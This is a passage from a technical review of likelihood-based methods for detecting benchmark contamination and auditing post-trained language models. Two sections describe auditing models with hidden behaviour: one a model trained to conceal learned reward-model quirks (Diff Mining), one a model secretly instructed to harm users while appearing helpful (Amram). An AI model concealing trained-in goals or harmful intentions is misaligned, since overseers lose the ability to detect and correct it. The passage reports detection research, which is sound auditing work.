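Wang and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, a standard method for keeping training stable. GRPO can make several updates from the same batch of sampled answers, and it tracks how far the model's probabilities have moved since the model wrote each answer. With a clipping range of 0.2, once training has raised the probability of part of a correct answer to 1.2 times its original value, that part stops contributing to further increases.

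Their analysis follows the average loss on the model's own correct answers. The membership gap is this loss on non-member questions minus the loss on member questions. For a single question, a small training step of size η changes the loss by

$$\Delta_x = -\eta\,\mu(x) + \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\Bigl(\ell, \sum_t \tilde{A}_t\Bigr) + O(\eta^2)$$

Here ℓ is the loss of a correct answer before the step, and the Ã terms are the pushes that training gives to that answer's tokens, after reweighting and clipping. The average push, μ, makes correct answers more probable, which lowers the loss. The covariance reflects a change in which correct answers the model writes. If training pushes hardest on improbable correct answers, the model writes them more often, and their higher loss brings the average back up.

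Without clipping, improbable correct answers tend to get the largest pushes, because they pass through points where the model was unlikely to succeed. This effect is stronger for unseen questions, whose correct answers vary more, and it roughly cancels the larger average push on those questions. Clipping affects improbable answers most, so it weakens this effect. The loss on unseen questions then drops further than the loss on seen ones, which closes the gap between them.

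An ablation on the Qwen model supports this account. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RAFT) also samples answers, but it simply keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on them. RAFT++ adds GRPO's reweighting and clipping. Starting from a Loss AUROC of 0.75, the results were:

| Training after contaminated SFT | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | not applicable | 0.78 |
| RAFT++ | 0.58 | 0.74 |
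| GRPO | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The theorem covers less than the experiment. It assumes the model can independently adjust its predictions at each point in a text, which a neural network can't do, and that each training step is small. It also assumes that reinforcement learning uses both member and non-member questions, whereas the main runs used neither. Wang and colleagues argue for the relative sizes of the terms from plausible properties of the two groups, and partly from the results, rather than derive them mathematically. The ablation is therefore stronger evidence that clipping matters, though it covers only one model and one score.

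Falling entropy is probably part of the cause. GRPO raised the probability that the Qwen model gives its answers in general, and an average log-probability cannot rise above zero. As the averages for both groups of questions approach zero, the largest possible difference between them shrinks.

Response-based tests can also fail without reinforcement learning. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took four models that already reasoned at length and fine-tuned them only on solutions to the member questions. Average accuracy rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, yet the AUROC of the Loss score was only 0.55 to 0.63, and that of LiRA 0.52 to 0.66. The models had become more certain of their answers to seen and unseen questions by similar amounts, which left little difference for the tests to detect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned ways of reasoning that carried over to similar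 questions. They recommend that developers release more intermediate checkpoints so that outsiders can run tests at each stage.

### Questions seen only in reinforcement learning

If a benchmark question is in the RLVR training data, the model may never be shown a reference solution. In that case, training is not directly aimed at raising that solution's probability.

Dai and colleagues tested this with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. They chose 128 problems that Qwen2-7B solved sometimes but not always, and made 64 of them members. One set of models had SFT on the reference solutions. Another had GRPO on 640 questions, a tenth of them members, with a reward for a correct final answer and a small bonus for putting it in the requested format. Dai and colleagues matched the two methods by how often the model met each member question, then scored the reference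 solutions:

| Training | Loss AUROC | Min-K% AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| SFT, one pass | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| RLVR, 10 steps | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| RLVR, 20 steps | 0.494 | 0.500 |

Dai and colleagues found a much stronger signal after two passes of SFT than Wang and colleagues found after 15 exposures in their Qwen experiment. The models and data differ, but a likely reason is that Dai and colleagues scored the exact text used in SFT.

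The RLVR model behaved differently on the two groups of questions even though the likelihood tests found nothing. Its accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on member questions and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members. The gap widened from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 15.9 points. This is weak evidence of a behavioural effect, because the interval almost reaches zero and more of the widening came from the decline on non-members than from the improvement on members.

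After 20 steps of training, the average loss on the reference solutions had risen by 0.56 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.75. But the rise was almost the same for members and non-members, differing by less than 0.01 nats. By contrast, SFT on the same data lowered the loss on members by 0.16 nats relative to non-members.

Dai and colleagues also measured, at each layer of the model, how well a newly trained probe and the model's own output layer could each predict the next token of a reference solution from the same internal state. After SFT, prediction improved more for members than for non-members, by 0.042 nats with the probe and 0.182 with the output layer. After RLVR, the differences were only 0.002 and 0.028. By these measures, RLVR left almost no trace of the reference solutions that was specific to members.

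Reinforcement learning can produce a likelihood signal when the reward depends on the text itself. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues examined a membership test that uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for reconstructing a suspected text, and found that this training did create a difference between members and non-members. They argue that likelihood tests respond best to training that acts directly on the quantity being scored. SFT on a solution does this, unlike a reward based only on the final answer.

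### Traces in the model's reasoning

The way a model answers may still show signs of RLVR contamination. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning often narrows a model to a few ways of solving a problem. They expect this narrowing to be stronger on questions for which the model received rewards.

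Their method, Self-Critique, asks the model to solve a problem, then shows it the first solution and asks for a different one. At each token of both solutions, the evaluator records the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. The score is the similarity between these two sequences, reduced if the solutions differ in length:

$$\mathrm{Score} = \cos(E_1, E_2) \times \frac{\min(|E_1|, |E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|, |E_2|)}$$

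*E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two entropy sequences, with zeros added to the end of the shorter one so that the cosine can be computed. If the cosine is 0.8 and the solutions are 300 and 400 tokens long, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A high score suggests that the model stayed on the same path despite being asked to change it. The evaluator needs token probabilities but not a reference solution. Using only the three most probable tokens at each position gave nearly the same results.

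To test the method, Tao and colleagues added known questions to reinforcement-learning data and kept similar ones aside. They used two AIME contests and two kinds of generated logic puzzle. Because the puzzles were generated for research, earlier exposure in pretraining was unlikely. The AUROC values were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights and Knaves | Satisfiability | Average | Perplexity, average |
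|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Self-Critique did better than perplexity in every column, but the AIME results are uncertain. With 15 members and 15 non-members, the AUROC of random guessing has a standard error of about 0.11, so a result of 0.72 is only about two standard errors above guessing. The agreement across puzzles and models is more convincing than any single value. On the puzzles, Self-Critique also had an AUROC of 0.60 or 0.61 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with each of three reinforcement-learning algorithms.

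Tao and colleagues checked whether the method depends on its prompt. Five rewordings of the request gave similar results on two datasets. When they removed the first solution and asked only for an unusual approach, AUROC fell close to 0.5. The method therefore seems to need a specific earlier answer for comparison.

Pretraining exposure makes it harder to tell whether a model saw a problem during reinforcement learning, because the model may follow a line of reasoning it learned in pretraining. Tao and colleagues tested this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that probably appeared in many pretraining corpora. They put half of its test questions into the reinforcement-learning data of a small Qwen model. Self-Critique's AUROC for identifying those questions was 0.59 across the full test set, 0.88 on the tenth that looked least familiar by a perplexity score, and 0.54 on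 a random tenth.

This supports the idea that earlier exposure hides the signal, but perplexity is a poor measure of that exposure because it also reflects how unusual a question's wording is, and perhaps how hard the question is. The method could work better on such questions even if pretraining exposure had no effect.

### Traces in internal states

In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) look for contamination in a model's internal states instead of its output. They hypothesise that when a model has memorised a question, it reacts unusually strongly to the removal of key information but unusually weakly to mere rewording.

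For each question, LaRA generates several similar ones, blanks out the important details in all of them and runs both versions of each through the model. At every layer, it measures how far the internal state moves when the details are removed, relative to the movement for the similar questions, and how closely the direction of that movement matches their average direction. It also measures how much the state varies across paraphrases of the blanked question. LaRA standardises these three measures against questions known to be clean and averages them into one score. Low variation across paraphrases counts as evidence of membership.

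Gwak and colleagues tested three released models with known reinforcement-learning data. On LIMR, LaRA had an AUROC of 0.80 and found 46% of members at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, combining LaRA with Self-Critique gave an AUROC of 0.73 and found 31% of members at the same false-alarm rate. With 30 non-members per model, a 5% limit allows only one false alarm, so these detection rates depend heavily on one or two questions.

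A larger concern is that the members and non-members differ in source as well as membership. The members were 30 olympiad-level problems from each model's own training set, and the non-members were 30 problems from AIME 2026, which have a recognisable style. Comparing each question with similar ones should remove some of this difference, but the paraphrases and blanks may work differently on the two kinds of problem. Randomly splitting one problem set before training, as Dai and colleagues did, would separate membership from style.

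LaRA's results may be compatible with the tiny internal differences Dai and colleagues found after RLVR. Dai and colleagues measured information about the tokens of a reference solution, while LaRA measures how a model reacts to changes in the question. A model could become sensitive to a question's details without learning anything specific about a solution it never saw. Running both methods on the same models and the same random split would test this explanation.

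### Preference data

In RLHF, only the reward model trains on the answers that people compared, whereas DPO trains the chat model on them directly. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu et al., 2024) found that models were much less likely to memorise data used for reward modelling and reinforcement learning than data used for direct fine-tuning. Examples memorised during the earlier fine-tuning stage mostly stayed memorised after RLHF. Models trained directly on preferences with IPO, the DPO variant discussed earlier, were more likely to reproduce training data than models trained with RLHF. The study tested whether a model reproduces code from its training data, which is stronger evidence of exposure than a slightly raised probability.

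Likelihood displacement also complicates membership tests on DPO data, because a preferred answer seen in training could be assigned a lower probability than an unseen one. An evaluator with the preferred answer, the rejected answer and the reference policy could instead test the margin between the two answers, which follows the training objective more closely than the preferred answer's probability does.

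Tao and colleagues tested Self-Critique on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after four kinds of preference tuning on UltraFeedback. Its AUROC was 0.62 after DPO and after RLHF with a standard algorithm, and 0.64 and 0.70 after two methods that assign credit token by token. The AUROC for perplexity ranged from 0.45 to 0.56. They computed perplexity on the models' own responses, so these results don't show whether the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers would have revealed which examples were in the training data.

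### When a negative result means something

When a test finds no contamination, the benchmark may be clean or the test may be too weak to detect a leak. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) shows how to tell which is the case when an evaluator wants to know whether any part of a benchmark leaked. Pooling a weak score over many questions can make it useful, because small differences add up.

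Suppose a fraction α of the benchmark leaked. The evaluator first measures a score's efficacy, *e*, on questions known to be seen or unseen. Efficacy is the difference between the average scores of the two groups, divided by the standard deviation among unseen questions. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the leak, the number of questions needed is roughly

$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.49}{\alpha\, e}\right)^2$$

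If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC determines efficacy. For a benchmark with a tenth of its questions leaked, the formula then gives:

| AUROC | Efficacy | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 1.73 | about 200 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | about 700 |
| 0.61 | 0.40 | about 4,000 |
| 0.51 | 0.035 | about 490,000 |

The fall from 0.75 to 0.61 that Wang and colleagues measured for the Loss score therefore raises the number of questions needed nearly sixfold. Their six benchmarks have 1,244 questions altogether, enough for a score of 0.75 but not for 0.61. If every question had leaked, a hundredth as many would be needed in either case, so even a weak score could be enough to detect that a developer had trained on a whole benchmark.

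If seen and unseen questions produce the same distribution of scores, testing more questions doesn't help. Shihab and colleagues prove that when observations carry no information about membership, no test based on them can detect seen texts at a higher rate than its false-alarm rate. The Loss score on reference solutions is close to this case after RLVR, with an AUROC of 0.494. A different kind of observation, such as Self-Critique's comparison of two solutions, could still carry information about membership.

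The simple formula is also unreliable when it gives a small sample size. Shihab and colleagues tested its sample sizes in nine experiments with suitable controls, and in all nine the detection rate was lower than the formula predicted. The measured efficacy held up well on new questions, so the error came from the formula's bell-curve approximation. Simulating the test before running it gave safer sample sizes.

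These calculations require seen and unseen control questions that match the benchmark. Shihab and colleagues recommend checking that a classifier given only the text cannot tell the two groups apart. In one of their own audits, all six comparisons failed this check because the groups came from different collections. They also cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 contamination audits were correct. An outsider testing a closed model usually has no questions known to have been in its training data, so they cannot tell how well a test works on that model, and a finding of "no evidence of contamination" is hard to interpret.

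## Where likelihood still gives reliable information

A log-likelihood depends on a text's length, vocabulary and style as well as on whatever the evaluator wants to measure. Evaluators can remove much of the effect of these other factors by comparing two scores that they affect in similar ways. Most of the sound uses of likelihood with chat-tuned models are comparisons of this kind, and they become less reliable as the factors affect the two scores more differently.

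### Two matched texts, one model

"The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny" form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in only one respect. They contain the same words, so length, rare words and unfamiliar style affect both log-likelihoods about equally. The difference between the log-likelihoods therefore mostly reflects which event the model treats as more likely.

Many effects of tuning cancel in the same way. Suppose a base model gives the two sentences log-likelihoods of −30 and −33 nats, and tuning lowers both by 4 nats. If each sentence has eight tokens, its perplexity rises by about 65%. But the first sentence is still about 20 times as probable as the second, so an evaluator who only compares the two gets the same result from both models.

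Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested this with the base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models. Some of their pairs swap the people or things in an event, which makes it either unlikely, as with the nanny, or impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher"). Others change the object, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". A model was right if it gave the plausible sentence the higher total log-probability. People had rated the same sentences for plausibility or for how typical the event was. The percentages of correct pairs were:

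| Pairs | People | Mistral, base | Mistral, tuned | Falcon, base | Falcon, tuned | MPT, base | MPT, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely swap | 95 | 82 | 73 | 79 | 74 | 71 | 71 |
| Impossible swap | 100 | 95 | 93 | 97 | 94 | 93 | 93 |
| Changed object | 99 | 91 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 93 | 93 |

Tuning made little difference in most of these comparisons. The largest change was a statistically significant 9-point drop for Mistral on unlikely swaps. Much of the tuned models' disadvantage came from active sentences. They did relatively better when the same events appeared in the passive ("The boy was tutored by the nanny"), so they probably had not lost knowledge about the events. Sentence pairs with changed objects are less closely matched than the swaps, because "award" and "battle" may differ in how common they are.

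Kauf and colleagues also asked the models directly which sentences were plausible, using four prompts. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all four, while Mistral's results varied with the wording. On the unlikely swaps, Mistral's percentages were:

| Method | Chance | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the sentences | 50 | 82 | 73 |
| Which of the two is more plausible? | 50 | 63 | 84 |
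| Is it plausible? (with a definition) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rate its plausibility from 1 to 7 | 50 | 46 | 61 |
| Is it plausible? (both answers must be right) | 25 | 14 | 46 |

The tuned model did best when asked a direct question, scoring 11 points higher than with its log-probabilities. Log-probabilities had the advantage of working on every model without a search for the right prompt. The comparison is also narrower than it looks, because for three of the four prompts Kauf and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed replies such as "1" and "2". Those results have the same weakness as letter scoring in exams. For the ratings, the models generated a number, and the results were similar whether or not the models were restricted to the allowed numbers.

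Matched comparisons can fail when the score includes words the evaluator does not care about. In a second experiment, the models scored "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" after two different sentences. In one, the girl had dressed up as a canary for Halloween, while the other described Anna only as a very cute child. Across 100 sets of sentences like these, the models gave the key word ("beak") a higher probability after the context that made it plausible 90% to 99% of the time. They gave the whole sentence a higher probability after that context only 76% to 84% of the time.

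Kauf and colleagues found that the models adjusted quickly after an unexpected word, and sometimes gave the words that followed it a higher probability than they had with the helpful context. Suppose the canary costume raises the log-probability of "beak" by 4 nats, but the rest of the sentence scores 5 nats higher with the irrelevant context. The whole sentence then scores 1 nat higher with the irrelevant context. Scoring only the word whose probability the context should change avoids this problem.

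### One text, two models

Dividing the probability that a tuned model gives a text by the one its reference policy gives removes much of the text's own difficulty, as in reference-based membership tests. The log of this ratio shows how tuning changed the text's probability. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective derived earlier, it equals the reward divided by β, minus log *Z*. As in the DPO loss, log *Z* cancels when an evaluator compares two answers to the same prompt. Suppose β is 0.1 and the two models give a pair of answers these log-probabilities:

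| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −40 | −55 |
| Tuned model | −41 | −52 |
| Log ratio | −1 | +3 |

The log ratios differ by 4, so B's reward is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 higher than A's. But A is about 60,000 times as probable under the tuned model, because the reference policy gave it a much higher probability than B. An evaluator who looked only at the tuned model's probabilities would conclude that training favoured A.

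Log ratios from different prompts aren't comparable in this way. If log *Z* is 6 for one prompt and 2 for another, a reward of 0.9 on the first and 0.5 on the second both give a log ratio of +3. This interpretation also assumes that training came close to the optimum and that the evaluator has the actual reference policy. If the evaluator uses the base model instead, the ratio includes everything that SFT changed. After DPO, the difference between two log ratios is still the quantity training tried to increase, but likelihood displacement can make both ratios negative.

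Even without a known reward, such ratios can help identify what training changed. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses them to infer which tasks developers fine-tuned a model on. For each task, the method takes example inputs and answers, computes the average log-probability per answer token under the model and under a possible ancestor, and averages the differences. A large increase from the ancestor to the model suggests that the training between them included that task. EZ-MIA, discussed earlier, similarly compares a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version to identify individual training texts.

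A large increase in log-probability on one task is weaker evidence that the model was trained on data for that task if other tasks show similar increases. If the average log-probability rises by 0.8 nats per token on translation, 0.7 on summaries and 0.7 on dialogue, the model may simply have learned to give direct answers. A rise of 0.8 on translation and 0.1 on the other two would be stronger evidence of training on translation data.

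In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) look for traces of training without choosing the tasks in advance. They run the tuned model and its base model on ordinary web text and compare the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. At each position, a token's logit difference equals its log probability ratio plus a constant that all tokens share, so the two measures rank tokens in the same order. With the suggested settings, the method records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, then lists the tokens recorded most often.

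A test of the method used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. The resulting list contained tokens related to at least a third of these claims. For example, "chocolate" matched the claim that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and "Kotlin" matched a claim about code in that programming language.

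Some tokens could be matched to a claim only by someone who already knew the claim. For example, "math" corresponds to the claim that reward models favour answers reassuring users that mathematics is difficult, which an auditor could not deduce from the token alone. The token list therefore suggests topics to test rather than identifying the behaviour. It also depends on the text used. Spanish or multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish, and grade-school mathematics problems produced a match to a claim about expressing probabilities as odds.

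In another test, Kocher and colleagues gave the list to an AI agent that had to identify what a model had been fine-tuned on. The agent did better with this list than with the output of an earlier method based on internal activations, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. The method can also detect accidental features of the data. In a model trained on false facts about cake baking and code comments, one group of tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

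### Perplexity on a model's own output

A fall in perplexity on generated text is a useful sign that a model's outputs have become narrower. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tracked it across the stages of tuning. They fine-tuned four base models on preferred answers from a public dataset, then trained each resulting model in two separate ways, with DPO and with PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF. At each stage, the models continued about 1,200 unfinished sentences chosen because they tend to lead to toxic text:

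| Model | Before tuning | After SFT | After SFT and PPO | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.25 | 6.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 6.40 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.55 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.02 |
| Llama-7B | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.72 | 5.94 |

Perplexity fell at every step, but the stage that lowered it most varied between models. SFT accounts for 82% of the total drop in Pythia-1.4B's DPO series and only 37% in Pythia-2.8B's. The researchers used much smaller learning rates for the two largest models, so the table does not show how size affects narrowing. Small differences between PPO and DPO may not recur in a second training run, because the published error estimates cover only repeated sampling from the same models.

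The comparison works because the prompts and sampling settings stayed the same, and changing either can lower perplexity on its own. However, the prompts were all of one kind, so the results do not show how much the models narrowed on ordinary requests.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the idea that RLHF narrows models more than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. Mode collapse here means that a model becomes much more confident and the entropy of its output falls. An earlier post had described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. Many readers blamed RLHF, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained this model by SFT on highly rated samples. Conjecture's researchers gave the same prompt to text-davinci-003, which was trained with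 RLHF, and it did not collapse to 97. Across four prompts, they found that the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

The evidence is limited to a few prompts, and OpenAI's interface did not return probabilities for every token. After writing the post, the researchers acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed RLHF making a model's answer probabilities more extreme. Their main claim was that they knew of no strong argument that RLHF should narrow outputs more than fine-tuning does.

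They also offered a theoretical reason to expect less collapse from RLHF than from ordinary fine-tuning. RLHF's KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference policy, which limits how far entropy can fall, and ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. But the limit can be loose. If a reference policy chooses evenly among the 101 integers from 0 to 100, always answering 97 gives a KL divergence of ln 101, or 4.6 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.46 units of reward. Raters have little reason to prefer 97, so RLHF may not change how the model picks numbers, but a strong preference for cheerful poems could easily outweigh a penalty of that size.

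This could help explain why a commenter on the post had the opposite impression, finding text-davinci-003's poems far more uniform than text-davinci-002's. The commenter argued that token-level entropy can miss this kind of sameness. Suppose a model's stories have two equally likely wordings at each of 100 points, but all end in a wedding party. Perplexity at those points is 2 and the number of possible texts is enormous, but readers get the same plot every time.

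Measuring how similar whole answers are to each other would address this, but it is hard to choose a good measure. The post's author had tried comparing the answers' embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning, but similar answers came out far apart. The Llama 2 study aligned the passages shared across 100 answers. This is a more direct measure, although it would not detect the wedding party if each story described it in different words.

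### Choosing among generated answers

When a model has produced several answers to the same question, perplexity can help decide which to trust. *ReThinker* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses it this way for expert-level science questions. The system makes five attempts at a question, criticises and revises each one, and then asks a model to select the best answer and explain its choice. It computes the perplexity of this explanation, not of the candidate answers. If the perplexity is high, the system runs further rounds of selection, giving the model its earlier choices and their perplexities.

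They tested the selection stage on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark written by experts. By their figures, at least one of the five candidates was right on 216 questions. The selector's results improved as they added each part of the method:

| Selection method | Right answers chosen | Share of the 216 |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 141 | 65.3% |
| Repeated judgments | 147 | 68.1% |
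| Perplexities added | 150 | 69.4% |
| Candidate order varied as well | 153 | 70.8% |

Adding perplexity produced three more correct answers, too few to rule out chance. The evidence that perplexity carries some information is stronger. Explanations of correct choices tended to have lower perplexity than explanations of wrong ones. In a separate comparison over several rounds, the selector with perplexities gained seven correct answers in the first round and then levelled off, while the selector without them lost some and fluctuated.

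Comparing the explanations' perplexities is relatively fair because one model wrote them all for the same purpose and in the same format. Comparing a terse explanation with a long, formulaic one would be less fair. The comparison also cannot correct a model that is confidently wrong. Feeding the perplexities back into the prompt may even make such a mistake harder to reverse, because the prompt then includes the model's earlier confidence as evidence for the same choice.

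### A base model scoring a tuned model's answers

Some researchers use a base model's perplexity to judge whether reinforcement learning (RL) taught a model new ways to reason. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports that base models assigned lower perplexity to answers from their RL-trained versions than to their own answers. According to the paper, this suggests that the base model was already likely to write such answers and that training only made them more frequent.

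The conclusion does not follow from perplexity alone, because it is an average per token and a wordier answer can lower it. A model that restates the question and announces each step adds many tokens that are easy to predict. Suppose a base model's own answer has 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 nats. The trained model's answer has 400 tokens, of which 399 have a loss of 0.15 nats and one, the step that solves the problem, has a loss of 10:

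| | Base model's answer | Trained model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 400 |
| Total loss in nats | 50 | 69.9 |
| Perplexity | 1.65 | 1.19 |

The trained model's answer has the lower perplexity, even though the base model would take the decisive step only about once in 22,000 attempts. Comparing total losses would not settle the question either, because longer texts nearly always have lower total probability and the same reasoning can be worded in many ways. An evaluator can look for individual tokens with unusually high loss, but the cause may be a surprising choice of words rather than a surprising idea.

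The same paper has stronger evidence for its conclusion from sampling than from perplexity. It reports that when *k* is large, base models match or exceed their RL-trained versions on pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found more mixed results in models trained to play chess, where they could check every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred after SFT. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that the SFT model had almost never made, along with some wrong ones.

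A base model's scores are more informative when the answer stays the same and only the context changes. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) used this comparison to test whether ordinary-looking answers reveal a hidden instruction. A chat-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B answered 300 everyday moral dilemmas. In one condition, its system prompt gave it a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpfully, because the situation offered no opportunity for harm. Amram removed answers that contained revealing words or that a judge model could tell apart from normal ones.

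The base model then scored each remaining answer after two descriptions of the assistant, one with the secret desire and one neutral. The score for an answer *x* to a question *q* is

$$\Lambda(x) = \log P(x \mid h_{\mathrm{harm}}, q) - \log P(x \mid h_{\mathrm{neutral}}, q)$$

where *h* is the description. Filler and length affect both terms, so they largely cancel. Summed over 30 answers, this score separated the secretly harmful condition from the condition without a hidden instruction with an AUROC of 0.94. When asked outright which instructions had produced the answers, GPT-4.1 reached 0.48 and the model that wrote them 0.36.

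As with membership scores, weak evidence adds up over many answers. In a related test, the model wrote number sequences after an instruction to love either owls or trains. One sequence gave an AUROC of 0.62, and 30 gave 0.96. If the scores were independent and followed bell curves of equal width, combining 30 of them would raise the AUROC from 0.62 to about 0.95, close to the measured result.

A base model from a different developer also worked. Qwen2.5's base model reached an AUROC of 0.82 on Olmo's answers in the secret-harm test, while Qwen's chat-tuned version reached only 0.61, even though it was given the exact system instructions. Amram suggests that base models resemble one another because they learn from similar text, and that post-training makes their likelihoods diverge.

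The method needs specific descriptions to compare. A description that mentioned only a hidden intention separated harmful answers from normal ones, but it also flagged the owl-loving model, which had no hidden intention. The base model favoured a description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant for almost any assistant's answer, so that description had to be left out of a comparison of several candidates. Given 30 answers and six candidate instructions, the base model identified the right instruction 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

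Amram's scores also overstated the strength of the evidence, so an auditor would have to recalibrate them before reading them as odds. More importantly, the hidden intentions came from system instructions. When developers worry about hidden goals, they mostly mean goals a model acquired in training, and the experiments do not show whether these leave a similar trace.

### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning

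Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to know in advance which model will benefit most. Held-out loss can help if the candidates differ mainly in how much pretraining they have had. Shen and colleagues pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games between people. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of reasoning and trained them on puzzles using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewarding them only when every move was right.

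Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL), the pretraining loss predicted how often a model would solve a puzzle in one attempt after a given amount of RL compute. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly constant amount to a model's score, and this amount grew with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The rate of success within 16 attempts barely changed during RL in the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better way to raise it.

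Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, using checkpoints trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and reached higher scores. The models in each experiment shared a basic design, a source of training data and a procedure for the later training stages. Two developers' base models would also differ in their data, so a lower loss on a given text might only show that one model had seen more text like it.

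The base model's pass@*k*, which measures performance on the task itself, is an alternative to held-out loss for predicting performance after reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early checkpoints of a model and found that those with a higher pass@*k* beforehand generally had a higher pass@*k* afterwards. Measuring pass@*k* requires generating many answers and grading them, whereas held-out loss requires one pass over existing text. But pass@*k* is more directly connected to training, because an algorithm such as GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it.

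A model's test scores after SFT can be a poor guide to its scores after RLVR. For *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one series based on Llama 3 8B, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. Models trained for eight passes over the same SFT examples scored higher after SFT than models trained for two passes, but lower after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest examples also improved SFT scores quickly, but those models gained less from reinforcement learning than models trained on randomly chosen examples.

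As Kang and colleagues repeated the SFT data, the loss on held-out reasoning examples eventually rose even while benchmark scores kept improving, which indicates overfitting. Models with a higher loss tended to gain less from reinforcement learning. Using this loss and pass@*k* at large *k* as predictors raised the share of variation explained by up to 50 percentage points. They recommend ruling out any SFT model that has both a lower score and a higher loss than another candidate.

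The held-out examples were worked solutions like those in the SFT data, so the test measures how well a model still predicts unseen solutions of the kind it was trained to write. Perplexity on news articles or encyclopedia entries may not predict the same outcome.

*EvoLM* (2025) found almost no correlation between validation perplexity and task accuracy in post-trained models. A reward model's scores of the answers predicted accuracy much better. This result does not conflict with the chess experiments, in which Shen and colleagues used loss before tuning to predict performance after a fixed recipe. *EvoLM* measured perplexity in the finished models, where it also reflected the effects of post-training.
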